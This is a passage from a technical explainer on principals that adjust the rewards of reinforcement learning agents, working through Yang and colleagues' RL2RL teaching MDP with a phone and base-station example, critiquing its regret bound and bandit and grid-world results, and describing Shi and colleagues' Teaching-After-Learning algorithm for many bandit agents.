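$$\begin{aligned} P(s_{u+1} \mid s_u, a_u) = \;& \mathbf{1}\bigl\{\tilde H_{u+1} = \tilde H_u \cup \{(e_u, k_u, \tilde X_u)\}\bigr\} \\ & \times \phi(k_{u+1} \mid e_{u+1}, \tilde H_{u+1}) \\ & \times P_{\text{raw}}(e_{u+2} \mid e_{u+1}, k_{u+1}) \\ & \times \rho(X_{u+1} \mid e_{u+1}, k_{u+1}) \; \kappa(Y_{u+1} \mid e_{u+1}, k_{u+1}) \end{aligned}$$

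The first line is 1 if the new history is the old one with the latest entry added, and 0 otherwise. In the second line, $\phi$ is the agent's learning rule, which gives the probability of each action based on the updated history. $P_{\text{raw}}$ then updates the environment, and $\rho$ and $\kappa$ produce the two rewards.

The principal's adjustment enters this formula only through $\tilde X_u$ in the first line, where it changes an entry in the agent's memory. That change may affect the agent's next choice, which may in turn change the next $Y$. The principal can influence the system-level reward only in this way, because it cannot act in the environment.

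### One time slot in numbers

In the phone 1 example, the phone's own reward is 0.9 on channel A and 0.7 on channel B, and the cell's reward is 0.5 on A and 0.7 on B. We assume the phone keeps one estimate for each channel, currently 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, and always uses the channel with the higher estimate. After each slot, it moves that channel's estimate halfway towards the reward it received. The station can adjust rewards in steps of 0.1, and $\alpha = 1$.

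The phone picks A, and the environment produces $X = 0.9$ and $Y = 0.5$. The station chooses $a = -0.5$, so the phone perceives a reward of 0.4 and adds "A, 0.4" to its history. Its estimate for A falls to 0.65. The station collects $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ for this slot. B has the higher estimate in the next slot, so the phone picks B. The environment produces 0.7 for both parties, the station changes nothing, and it collects 0.7.

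The cut lowered the station's outcome in that slot from 0.5 to 0 and could not improve it, because the phone had already acted and $Y$ had already come in. A principal that considered only the present slot would therefore never adjust anything. The station benefits afterwards, by 0.2 per slot for as long as the phone stays on B. With $n$ slots still to come, the station gets $0.5 + 0.5n$ if it leaves the phone alone and $0.7n$ if it makes the cut. The station does better with the cut if $0.2n > 0.5$, which means at least three slots must remain.

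The size of the cut matters too. The table compares four choices when ten more slots follow and the station makes no further changes.

| Adjustment | Reward the phone perceives | New estimate for A | Next channel | Station's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | A | 5.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | A | 5.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.65 | B | 7.0 |
| −0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | B | 6.6 |

A cut of 0.3 is worse than no cut here, because it counts against the station and the phone stays on A. A second cut of 0.3 in the next slot would move the phone off A, but the cuts would total 0.6 instead of 0.5 and the station would have lost a slot.

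In general, the best total that the principal can expect after adjustment $a$ is

$$Q^*(s_u, a) = Y_u - \alpha \lvert a \rvert + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*(s_{u+1}) \mid s_u, a\bigr]$$

where $V^*$ is the value of a state under the best teaching policy. Adjusting by $a$ beats doing nothing when

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*(s_{u+1}) \mid s_u, a\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[V^*(s_{u+1}) \mid s_u, 0\bigr] > \alpha \lvert a \rvert$$

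The left side is how much more the principal can expect from the rest of the agent's life because of the correction. If $\alpha$ were 5, the cut of 0.5 would subtract 2.5 from the station's return, and the station would need at least 13 more slots to make up the loss. A phone only passing through the cell may therefore not be worth teaching. In a phone's last slot, the left side is zero, so no correction is worth making.

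Suppose the phone occasionally tries a channel at random, and later tries A again. An unadjusted reward of 0.9 would raise its estimate for A from 0.65 to 0.775, and it would go back to A. This time a cut of 0.2 is enough to prevent that. The phone perceives 0.7, and moving halfway from 0.65 to 0.7 leaves the estimate at 0.675, still below B's. The best adjustment for the same channel, with the same measured quality, is therefore $-0.5$ at first and $-0.2$ later, because the phone's history has changed. A principal that ignored this history would either cut the reward more than necessary in one case or cut it too little to keep the phone off A in the other.

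A teacher that knows the learning rule can calculate the right reward by solving the update for it, as the teacher in the model of Zhang and colleagues does. For this phone, the new estimate is $0.45 + 0.5\tilde X$, so any $\tilde X$ below 0.5 brings it under 0.7. Yang's station is not told that the phone moves its estimates halfway, or even that it keeps estimates. It has to learn from one phone after another that a single cut of 0.5 tends to work and a single cut of 0.3 tends not to.

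Another advantage of the construction, according to Yang and colleagues, is that it gives "the best way to teach" an exact meaning. Earlier work on reward adjustment usually offered a scheme with a guarantee, for example that the total cost grows more slowly than the running time. The rule of cutting channel A's reward to 0 has that kind of guarantee, and in the 10,000-slot example it cost the station about 75. Whether the station should spend 75 depends on what it gets in return. If the cell gained only 0.005 per slot from the phone's use of B, the whole run would bring in less than 50, and the station would do better to leave the phone on A. A fixed scheme for reaching a target leaves out this comparison, but the teaching MDP includes it because doing nothing is one of the policies the principal can choose.

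### Teaching one agent after another

To solve the teaching MDP, the principal needs experience of it, and a single agent provides only one episode. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that $M$ agents enter the system in turn and that the same principal teaches them all. Their algorithm, RL2RL (from "RL to teach RL"), runs entirely on the principal's side:

1. The principal sets up the teaching MDP and picks an initial teaching policy.
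2. A new agent arrives, and the principal starts an empty history for it.
3. The principal observes the raw state $e_u$ and sees the agent take action $k_u$.
4. It observes both rewards, $X_u$ and $Y_u$, and puts everything together with the history to form the state $s_u$.
5. It draws an adjustment $a_u$ at random, using the probabilities that its current teaching policy assigns to the adjustments in that state.
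6. It collects its own reward, $Y_u - \alpha \lvert a_u \rvert$.
7. It passes the adjusted reward $X_u + a_u$ on to the agent.
8. It adds the state, the action and the adjusted reward to the agent's history, then goes back to line 3 until the agent has lived through all $U$ steps.
9. It updates its teaching policy and turns to the next agent at line 2.

The station learns much more slowly than the phones. A phone may update its behavior after every slot, whereas the station updates its teaching policy once per phone. While teaching phone 1, the station can respond to that phone's history but cannot improve its policy. The state contains the current value of $Y$ but not earlier ones, so the station also cannot use past values to work out during phone 1's life that B is the better channel for the cell. Most of what it learns about the cell from phone 1 will benefit later phones. Phone 1 itself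 is taught using the initial policy, and the resulting mistakes harm the cell.

This arrangement suits a base station that serves a steady stream of phones, but if the principal has only one long-lived agent, the algorithm as written would never reach its first update.

Yang and colleagues deliberately leave the update in line 9 open to any reinforcement learning method. They present this as a practical advantage, since the principal can choose one that suits its application, memory and computing power. They also describe an ideal case in which the principal knows both the raw MDP and the agent's learning rule. It could then calculate the best teaching policy without learning, using a standard planning method such as value iteration, which works out the value of every state by repeated passes over all of them. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the optimal strategy for teaching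 a Q-learner is NP-hard, even for their well-informed teacher.

### What the regret theorem promises

The principal's regret compares the teaching that each agent received with the best possible teaching. If $\pi^{(m)}$ is the policy the principal uses on agent $m$, and $s_1^{(m)}$ is the state in which that agent's life begins, the regret over $M$ agents is

$$\text{Reg}(M) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left[ V^*_1\bigl(s_1^{(m)}\bigr) - V^{\pi^{(m)}}_1\bigl(s_1^{(m)}\bigr) \right]$$

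Each term is the expected shortfall, over one agent's whole life, in system-level reward minus adjustment costs. The theorem asserts that some way of updating the policy keeps this sum within

$$\text{Reg}(M) = \tilde O\Bigl(\text{poly}\bigl(FG\,\lvert S \rvert\, A\bigr)\,\sqrt{M}\Bigr)$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for a chosen failure probability $\delta$. Here $\lvert S \rvert$ is the number of states in the teaching MDP, $A$ the number of possible adjustments, and "poly" some polynomial that the theorem does not specify. The tilde over the $O$ hides logarithmic factors.

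If total regret over $M$ agents grows as $\sqrt{M}$, average regret per agent shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$. Quadrupling the number of agents halves the bound on average regret. As $M$ grows, the bound approaches zero, so the principal's average performance approaches that of the best teaching policy.

A result of this form is easy to believe. Once each agent's life counts as one episode of an MDP with finitely many states, existing theory applies. Murphy gives $\sqrt{HSAT}$, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as the smallest worst-case regret that any method can achieve in such an MDP, where $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the total number of steps. In the teaching MDP, $H = U$ and $T = MU$, so the formula becomes

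$$\sqrt{U \cdot \lvert S \rvert \cdot A \cdot MU} = U\sqrt{\lvert S \rvert\, A\, M}$$

which has the square root of $M$ that the theorem asserts and a polynomial in the other quantities.

The theorem requires the agents to be comparable, since it uses one $V^*$ as the benchmark for all of them and the transition formula contains one learning rule $\phi$. It still applies to a cell in which some phones run UCB1 and others run something else, provided that each new arrival is a random draw from the same mix. The mixture then behaves like a single, more complicated learning rule, and each phone's choices, which are part of the history, can help a good teaching policy infer which kind of phone it is dealing with. But if a new generation of phones with different software replaces the old one, the earlier phones' behavior no longer indicates how the next will respond, and the guarantee no longer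 holds.

### Why the number of histories defeats it

The problem is that $\lvert S \rvert$ is very large. In a bandit with 5 arms and 3 rewards that the agent can perceive, each step adds one of 15 possible entries to the history. There are therefore 15 possible histories after one step, 225 after two, and $15^{10}$, about 577 billion, after ten.

Murphy's formula lets us estimate how many agents the principal must teach before the bound is informative. If the principal's reward per step varies within a range of about 1, even the worst teaching loses at most about $U$ per agent. The bound on the average loss, $U\sqrt{\lvert S \rvert A / M}$, is smaller than this only when $M$ exceeds $\lvert S \rvert A$. The table shows this threshold for 3 possible adjustments, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

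| Steps in the agent's life | Possible histories | Agents needed before the bound says anything |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 675 |
| 5 | 759,375 | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 577 billion | 1.7 trillion |
| 20 | $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ | $10^{24}$ |

A station that met a thousand new phones a day would need almost five million years to meet 1.7 trillion of them, and each would have used the network for only ten slots. For a phone that runs for 10,000 slots, the number of possible histories has 11,761 digits. These figures are optimistic because they use the best achievable bound and count only histories, not the other entries in the state. If perceived rewards could take any value between 0 and 1, there would be infinitely many histories and the bound would guarantee nothing from the start.

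Yang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the teaching episode. The principal may still teach well, because actual regret can be far below an upper bound, and Murphy's formula describes the hardest MDPs of a given size, whereas a teaching MDP has a good deal of structure. Most of its parts are small, and only $\phi$ depends on the history. In the bandit with 5 arms, $\kappa$ reduces to five average rewards for the principal, which a few hundred pulls would reveal fairly well. Nearly all of the 577 billion states arise because the principal assumes nothing about how the agent learns, so it has to allow for a phone that reacts differently to every sequence of ten slots, which no real phone does. A principal that assumed something about the learner could use far fewer states.

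There is also no published proof showing what the polynomial is or which update rule achieves the bound. The March 2023 conference paper states the theorem and defers the "specific designs and analysis" to a journal version, which does not seem to have appeared. It is not in Chengshuai Shi's list of his own papers (*Publication*, as of May 2026) or Cong Shen's (*Publication by Years*, as of June 2026). Both lists include a November 2023 journal article with a similar title, but that is the separate work on federated bandits. Yang's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning Designs for Wireless Network Optimization* (2024), includes a teaching scheme for principal-client problems, but its abstract mentions neither a regret bound nor a proof.

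In their experiments, Yang and colleagues keep the state to a manageable size by replacing the full history with a short summary, such as how often the agent has pulled each arm and the average result. The theorem applies to the summary only if it keeps everything in the history that affects the agent's next choice, and a principal that does not know the learning rule cannot be sure that it does.

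## What the bandit and grid-world experiments showed

Yang and colleagues tested RL2RL in simulation, on a five-armed bandit and on a grid in which the agent looks for a goal. They compared it with other teaching methods only on the bandit, so most of the evidence comes from there.

### Five arms and one target

Each of the bandit's five arms has one average reward for the agent and another for the principal. The agent's averages are random numbers between 0 and 1. Individual rewards vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, so the agent learns very little from a single pull. For the principal, one randomly chosen target arm has an average of 1 and the other four have 0. The agent runs UCB1. After each pull, the principal can add 1 to the agent's reward, subtract 1, or leave it unchanged.

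The principal learns to teach by one of two standard methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes successful actions more likely but limits how far one update can usefully shift the policy. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proposed the other method, SAC, which seeks high reward while keeping the choice of actions as random as possible. SAC was originally designed for continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies to a joint. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (2019) adapts it to a fixed list of actions like the three here, but Yang and colleagues do not say which version they used.

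They compared RL2RL with three fixed rules:

| Rule | When the agent pulls the target arm | When the agent pulls another arm |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering (Baseline 1) | No change | Lower the reward to 0 |
| Combined (Baseline 2) | Raise the reward to 1 | Lower the reward to 0 |
| Raising (Baseline 3) | Raise the reward to 1 | No change |

Yang and colleagues take the lowering rule from *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (Wang, Xu and Wang, 2021), in which an attacker leaves the target arm alone and makes the others look worse. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) had already used the idea against UCB and epsilon-greedy learners. As in the two-channel example, the rule requires little adjustment of the rewards in a long run.

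All three rules must be given the target arm, whereas the RL2RL principal has to find it. Finding it is fairly easy in this bandit, because the target is worth 1 more to the principal than any other arm.

### Ten numbers instead of a history

In the bandit experiment, Yang and colleagues replace the agent's full history with a summary of ten numbers: the average perceived reward and the pull count for each of the five arms. They found that this summary worked better than some simpler approaches, such as keeping only the most recent part of the history.

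The summary suits UCB1 because UCB1 computes its next choice from exactly these numbers. A learner that gives more weight to recent rewards would be harder to summarise. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0 for an arm and moves halfway towards each new reward. After rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, its estimate is 0.75. After 1, 1, 0 and 0, it is about 0.19. In both cases the average is 0.5 and the count is 4, so the principal's summary would be the same for both agents, although they may well choose different arms next.

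The bandit experiment therefore does not test the claim that RL2RL can teach any reinforcement learning agent. Yang and colleagues chose the summary with common bandit algorithms in mind, so they relied on some knowledge of the learner. They report similar gains with other bandit algorithms but give no figures. They also do not describe a test in which a principal trained on one learning rule has to teach an agent that uses another. Banerjee, Phade and colleagues (2023) report such a test in a similar bandit in *MERMAIDE*.

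### The scores

The next table covers nine settings, which combine three levels of adjustment cost with three values for the agent's average reward from the target arm. Without adjustments, the agent has little reason to choose the target when this average is 0.1, but will often favour it at 0.9. The score is the principal's total reward minus its adjustment costs. The RL2RL principal uses PPO. Bold marks the highest score in each row.

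| Cost $\alpha$ | Agent's average for the target arm | Lowering | Combined | Raising | RL2RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | −21.2 ± 3.5 | −11.2 ± 1.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | **5.1 ± 1.2** |
| 1 | 0.5 | **30.1 ± 7.5** | −8.0 ± 1.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | **58.2 ± 4.5** | −4.1 ± 1.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 49.7 ± 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 21.2 ± 4.5 | **33.3 ± 2.5** | 1.5 ± 7.2 | 25.1 ± 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 37.5 ± 6.5 | 38.5 ± 2.1 | 33.5 ± 2.4 | **38.7 ± 2.5** |
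| 0.5 | 0.9 | **68.2 ± 3.5** | 42.5 ± 1.3 | 40.3 ± 1.5 | 57.7 ± 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.2 ± 8.5 | **70.6 ± 0.5** | 37.6 ± 7.3 | 65.9 ± 9.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 70.8 ± 5.5 | **78.6 ± 0.8** | 53.5 ± 5.3 | 70.5 ± 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 75.4 ± 3.5 | **82.1 ± 0.5** | 74.6 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 5.3 |
| Average | | 40.6 | 36.1 | 26.9 | **45.5** |

The averages are as printed; recomputing them from the rows gives slightly lower figures for the three fixed rules (40.4, 35.8 and 26.8).

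RL2RL has the best average across the nine settings and never falls below zero, which Yang and colleagues present as its main strength. But it has the highest score in only two settings, and in one of those it leads the combined rule by 0.2, far less than the margin of error. The abstract's claim that RL2RL achieves "the best tradeoff" between reward and cost is true of the average but not of most individual settings.

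RL2RL's lead over the lowering rule comes entirely from the three rows where the target's average is 0.1. In the other six, the lowering rule averages 56.7 and RL2RL 52.3. A principal that knows the target could also choose its rule by cost, since Yang and colleagues assume that it knows $\alpha$. Using the lowering rule at the two higher cost levels and the combined rule at the lowest would average 47.3, a little more than RL2RL. This choice relies on hindsight and still requires knowing the target. RL2RL comes close without that knowledge, which is a real achievement, but its principal had to teach earlier agents first, while the fixed rules work on the very first agent. The table does not include how many earlier agents RL2RL needed.

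### Does RL2RL always win when adjustments are expensive?

Before presenting these nine settings, Yang and colleagues describe a test at $\alpha = 1$ with the agent's averages drawn at random. They state that when the cost is large, RL2RL "always outperforms the three baselines". But the lowering rule scores higher than RL2RL in two of the three rows at that cost.

The two results are compatible if "always" refers to the average over environments. Each curve in the random test averages the same 100 environments, and the target's average for the agent could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Some of those environments will resemble the first row of the table, where the lowering rule does very badly. Averaged over the three high-cost rows, RL2RL scores 25.4 and the lowering rule 22.4. The random test could show a similar lead for RL2RL even if the lowering rule did better in most environments.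 The margins of error overlap in both rows where the lowering rule leads, so the table does not firmly establish that it is better there.

The raising rule's scores at high cost are odder because they are exactly 0.0, with no variation, whatever the target's average. A simple explanation is that the rule adds a full 1 to the reward each time instead of raising it to 1. Each pull of the target arm would then give the principal 1 and cost it 1, while pulls of other arms would give and cost nothing, so the total would be zero however often the agent pulled the target. Under the rule as described, raising an average of 0.9 to 1 would cost about 0.1 per pull and leave a profit of 0.9.

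If this explanation is right, the agent should pull the target equally often at the other two cost levels, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, because it never sees the cost. The principal would keep 0.5 per pull of the target at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $\alpha = 0.1$, so dividing the scores by these amounts gives the number of pulls. When the target's average is 0.9, the results are about 81 and 83 pulls, which match well. When it is 0.5, they are 67 and 59. When it is 0.1, they are 3 and 42, a gap that the stated errors do not easily explain. The explanation accounts for the zeros, but the score of 1.5 at medium cost is still puzzling.

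If the combined rule also changes every reward by 1, it cannot get a positive score at $\alpha = 1$, because it at best breaks even on pulls of the target arm and loses 1 on each pull of any other arm. Two of the three competitors therefore cannot get a positive score when $\alpha$ is high, so beating them there is weak evidence of how well RL2RL teaches.

The combined rule's scores also allow a rough estimate of how long each agent learns, which the table omits. If the rule adjusts every reward by 1, reducing $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the score by 0.4 per pull. The scores rise by 37 to 40, which suggests 93 to 100 pulls. The same calculation for reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 gives 89 to 93 pulls.

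This is a short run for a UCB1 learner with five arms and noisy rewards, which puts the lowering rule at a disadvantage. The rule's costs come early, while the agent is still exploring, but its benefits continue for as long as the agent stays on the target. For example, if the target averages 0.1 and the rule lowers four other arms from 0.5 to −0.5, the method used earlier for the two channels gives a total of about 180 pulls of the other arms over 10,000 pulls. At $\alpha = 1$ the principal would then score about 9,600 out of a possible 10,000. The −21.2 in the table, which does most to lower the rule's average at high cost, reflects agents that stop learning just as the teaching begins to help. The rule would probably compare better at a base station whose phones stay for hours.

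### The missing comparison with doing nothing

Yang and colleagues do not report how the principal would score if it never adjusted any rewards, but this can be calculated for the random test without a simulation. The target is equally likely to be any of the five arms, so an agent left alone pulls it a fifth of the time on average, whatever its learning rule. The principal would therefore score about 20 in 100 pulls without adjusting any rewards. If the raising and combined rules work as the zeros suggest, this is better than either rule's score at $\alpha = 1$.

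We can also make a rough estimate for the high-cost rows of the table. We assume 100 pulls and an average of 0.5 for each of the other four arms, ignore the noise, and apply the UCB1 formula as before.

| Agent's average for the target arm | Doing nothing (estimate) | RL2RL at $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 21.3 |
| 0.9 | 48 | 49.7 |

The figures are very close. At high cost, the principal may have learned mainly to leave the agent alone, which would be sensible when an adjustment costs as much as a pull of the target arm brings in. But the estimates could easily be off by ten pulls. For the lowering rule with a target average of 0.9, the same method gives 88 pulls of the target, while the scores imply about 79. So it is unclear whether RL2RL's teaching gained anything at $\alpha = 1$. The evidence that teaching helped is much stronger at $\alpha = 0.1$, where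 RL2RL scored 65.9 with the least favourable target and leaving the agent alone would have scored about 9.

In Banerjee and colleagues' bandit experiments, agents choose among ten arms for 200 steps, and the principal incurs a penalty proportional to the size of each reward adjustment. The principal scored between 3 and 12 without intervening, whereas the best method reached 154 with the agents that explored least. But when the researchers trained two simpler learning principals on agents that picked at random half the time, those principals learned to stop intervening. They scored between 2 and 11 on epsilon-greedy agents, about the same as doing nothing. Without the no-intervention baseline, these low positive scores could have been mistaken for modest success at teaching.

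### A second goal on the grid

The grid world has more than one state, so the agent has to learn a route. The agent gets −1 for each step and 1 for reaching its own goal. The principal also gets 1 when the agent reaches that goal, but gets a larger reward if the agent visits a second goal. The agent does not know that this second goal has any value. It uses tabular Q-learning, and at each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. The principal uses PPO and has to discover the second goal from the reward it receives when agents reach that goal by chance.

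Suppose the direct route to the agent's goal takes 6 steps and the route through the principal's goal takes 10. The detour adds 4 to the agent's total step penalty. Ignoring discounting, the principal must improve the longer route by more than 4 relative to the direct one, which takes at least five adjustments of size 1. It could cancel the penalty for five steps on the longer route, but it would have to do so on every trip. If it instead added a penalty to five steps on the direct route, it would make fewer adjustments once the agent had switched.

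The evidence that RL2RL solves this problem is a pair of maps of how many times the agent visited each square before and after the principal was trained. Yang and colleagues interpret them as showing that the principal finds the better route and teaches it to the agent. The maps are good evidence that the agent's behaviour changed, but we cannot tell from them which adjustments caused the change or how much extra reward those adjustments required. The paper reports no scores for this experiment and no comparison with other teaching methods, so we also cannot tell whether the result justified the extra reward.

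The principal's summary of the history is also less complete than in the bandit. It gives the number of visits to each square and the average reward there. A Q-learner keeps a separate value for each direction it can take from a square, and those values depend on the order of its experiences. Two agents with identical summaries can therefore have different Q-tables and choose different moves. Yang and colleagues also mention using the Q-table to represent the history, but don't make clear whether the principal sees it. If it does, the principal has access to the learner's internal values, which a base station would not normally have.

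The grid-world agent always knows which square it is on, although its moves are uncertain. The bandit has only one state, so the state isn't hidden from the agent in either experiment. A test with hidden states could use a grid with identical-looking squares, like the corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues.

Both experiments also involve one agent at a time. In a real cell, many phones learn at once and interfere with one another, so moving one phone to channel B may make B worse for the phones already there. The station would have to teach each phone while the other phones' responses kept changing the rewards it was trying to adjust.

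## Finding the best behaviour while teaching it

Shi and colleagues study many agents that learn simultaneously, each using its own bandit rule on the same arms. They prove that a principal can find the arm that is best for the agents on average and steer all of them to it, with regret and the total adjustment to rewards both growing only logarithmically with time. The corresponding bound for the general learned principal of Yang and colleagues has no published proof and is too loose to be useful. Shi and colleagues get their stronger result by assuming that there is only one state, that each arm's average rewards stay fixed, and that the agents do not affect one another. In their model, for example, ten phones can share a channel without slowing it down.

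### A view made of many partial views

Write $\mu_{k,m}$ for the average reward that arm $k$ gives agent $m$. With $M$ agents, the arm's value to the system is

$$\nu_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mu_{k,m}$$

The table shows one of the test cases that Shi and colleagues use, with five agents and five arms.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
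| Agent 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Agent 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Agent 4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Agent 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| System | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Arm 5 is best for the system, but only agents 3 and 5 would settle on it by themselves. The other three would choose arms 2, 3 and 4, and the system would lose 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 per step, respectively. Over 50,000 steps, these losses would total about 30,000.

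The principal cannot observe the bottom row of the table directly, so it estimates that row from the agents' unadjusted rewards. No agent could do this alone. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Federated Multi-armed Bandits with Fully Distributed Communication* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limitation by letting cooperative agents exchange estimates with their neighbours. A base station can pool the rewards easily because it measures the connections itself. Where the agents hold the measurements, they may want something in return for sharing them. *Incentivized Communication for Federated Bandits* (2023) studies a server that must give its clients a reason to share their data. In *Pay to Learn, Share to Earn* (2026), the agents instead buy information from the server, and what they spend counts towards their regret.

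The averaging model comes from *Federated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shi and Shen, 2021), where the agents follow a common protocol. Shi and Shen showed that the best achievable order of regret then does not depend on the number of agents, because the agents share the exploration. Agents that follow their own rules can still share it, but the principal has to teach the result to each of them separately.

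### Two simple methods that fail

The principal could pick an arm at random and teach it as if it were the best, by lowering the rewards of all the others to 0. Shi and colleagues call this "Naively-Guess". The total adjustment to the rewards grows only logarithmically, as it does for any known target, but a wrong guess keeps the agents on the wrong arm permanently. In the example, guessing arm 1 loses 2.0 per step across the five agents. The average loss over the five possible guesses is 1.0 per step, so a random guess does worse here than leaving the agents alone, which loses 0.6.

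"Naively-Align" replaces each agent's reward with the system-level reward. This baseline requires the principal to observe that reward, which the real problem rules out. Every agent now learns from the right averages and finds arm 5 with logarithmic regret. But the adjustments never stop, because arm 5 still gives agent 4 an average reward of 0.4, which the principal has to raise to 0.7 at every step. Across the five agents, the adjustments total at least 0.8 per step on average. The total is about 2.1 if all rewards are independent and either 0 or 1, since the principal then often has to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse even when the averages are close.

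The base station had the same problem when it raised channel B's reward. To adjust the rewards less in total, a method must leave the best arm's rewards unchanged once the principal has found that arm.

### Teaching-After-Learning

Shi and colleagues' first algorithm, Teaching-After-Learning (TAL), separates the search for the best arm from the teaching. In the learning phase, the principal records the real rewards but replaces each one with the same number $\gamma_1$, so the arms look identical to the agents. A UCB1 agent then has the same average for every arm and chooses the one with the largest bonus, which is the one it has pulled least. Its pull counts therefore never differ by more than one.

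It does so in epochs. In epoch $\psi$, it waits until every agent has pulled every arm another

$$f(\psi) = \frac{2^{2\psi+3}}{M}\,\ln\!\left(2KT^2\right)$$

times, where $K$ is the number of arms and $T$ the total number of steps. From these new pulls alone, it estimates each arm's value to the system and puts an interval of $\pm 2^{-\psi-2}$ around the estimate. The learning phase ends when the lower end of one arm's interval reaches or passes the upper end of every other. If no arm is that far ahead, another epoch begins with four times as many pulls and intervals half as wide. The chance that any interval ever misses the true value is at most $1/T$, by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random numbers is likely to stray.

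Take 10 agents, 5 arms and 100,000 steps, and suppose the best arm leads the runner-up by 0.2.

| Epoch | New pulls per agent and arm | Steps so far | Half-width of the interval | Estimated lead needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 405 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 324 | 2,026 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1,297 | 8,510 | 0.031 | 0.0625 |

As long as the intervals hold, the estimated lead differs from the true one by at most two half-widths. After the third epoch, the estimated lead is therefore at least 0.1375, above the 0.0625 needed, so the learning phase ends within about 8,500 steps with a probability of at least 0.99999. It will usually end after about 2,000 steps. By the second epoch the principal has over 3,200 pooled rewards for each arm, and the typical error in the estimated lead is about 0.012. A true lead of 0.2 would then almost always produce an estimate above 0.125, which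 is enough to end the phase.

The number of agents appears in the denominator of $f(\psi)$ because all their rewards go into one average. With 100 agents instead of 10, the guarantee would need about 850 steps, but the total number of pulls would stay the same, at roughly 85,000.

In the teaching phase, the principal leaves the winning arm's rewards unchanged and replaces all other rewards with a low number $\gamma_2$, usually 0. The principal uses the same rule when the target is known, but here the agents no longer start with empty memories.

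### The warm start

Suppose that $\gamma_1 = 1$ and the learning phase lasts the full 8,510 steps. By the end, each agent has received 1,702 rewards of 1 from every arm. When the principal then starts giving an agent zeros for a losing arm, it takes 1,702 of them to bring that arm's average reward down to 0.5. Shi and colleagues call this a warm start, and analysing it is the main technical difficulty of their paper.

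We can estimate its effect by setting the arms' UCB1 scores equal at the end of the run, as in the two-channel example. The table shows how many more times the agent pulls each losing arm after teaching begins.

| Steps before teaching begins | If the winning arm gives the agent 0.5 | If it gives the agent 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (target known in advance) | 90 | 500 |
| 2,026 | 680 | 2,640 |
| 8,510 | 2,090 | 7,280 |

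In the worst case shown, the agent pulls the four losing arms for about 29,000 steps while it unlearns what the principal taught it earlier. An agent that gets little reward from the winning arm takes the longest to do this, because the averages of the losing arms must fall further.

For a UCB1 agent whose average reward from the winning arm is $\mu_{\dagger,m}$, Shi and colleagues prove that the number of further pulls of each losing arm is at most of the order

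$$\frac{(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)\,T_1}{K\,(\mu_{\dagger,m}-\gamma_2)} + \frac{\ln T}{(\mu_{\dagger,m}-\gamma_2)^2}$$

where $T_1$ is the length of the learning phase. The first term is the unlearning and the second is what an agent with no history would need.

The proof requires $\gamma_1 \ge \mu_{\dagger,m}$, so that the agent starts out too optimistic about the winning arm and keeps trying it. Since the principal doesn't know $\mu_{\dagger,m}$, the safe choice is $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0$. The same arithmetic suggests that $\gamma_1 = 0$ would often work much better. An agent that has seen 1,702 zeros from every arm needs only one or two good rewards from the winning arm to put it ahead, and has no high estimates of the losing arms to unlearn. Shi and colleagues say they chose their values to make the analysis possible, and that UCB1 agents also did reasonably well with $\gamma_1 = 0$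 in their experiments.

For epsilon-greedy agents, the proof uses $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 0$. All averages stay at zero during the learning phase, so the agent chooses among tied arms at random and tries them about equally often. Once teaching starts, the first non-zero reward gives the winning arm the highest average, and the agent then chooses other arms only in its random picks. This requires the agent to break ties at random. If it always takes the first of several tied arms, it will try the others only through random picks, which become rarer over time, and the learning phase could fail to finish before the run ends.

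### What the bounds guarantee

Let $\Delta_k$ be the amount by which arm $k$ trails the best arm in value to the system, and $\Delta_{\min}$ and $\Delta_{\max}$ the smallest and largest of these gaps. With UCB1 agents, $\gamma_1 = 1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0$, the total regret of TAL is

$$O\!\left(\sum_{m}\sum_{k \ne \dagger}\left[\frac{\Delta_k \ln T}{\mu_{\dagger,m}\,M\,\Delta_{\min}^2} + \frac{\Delta_k \ln T}{\mu_{\dagger,m}^2}\right]\right)$$

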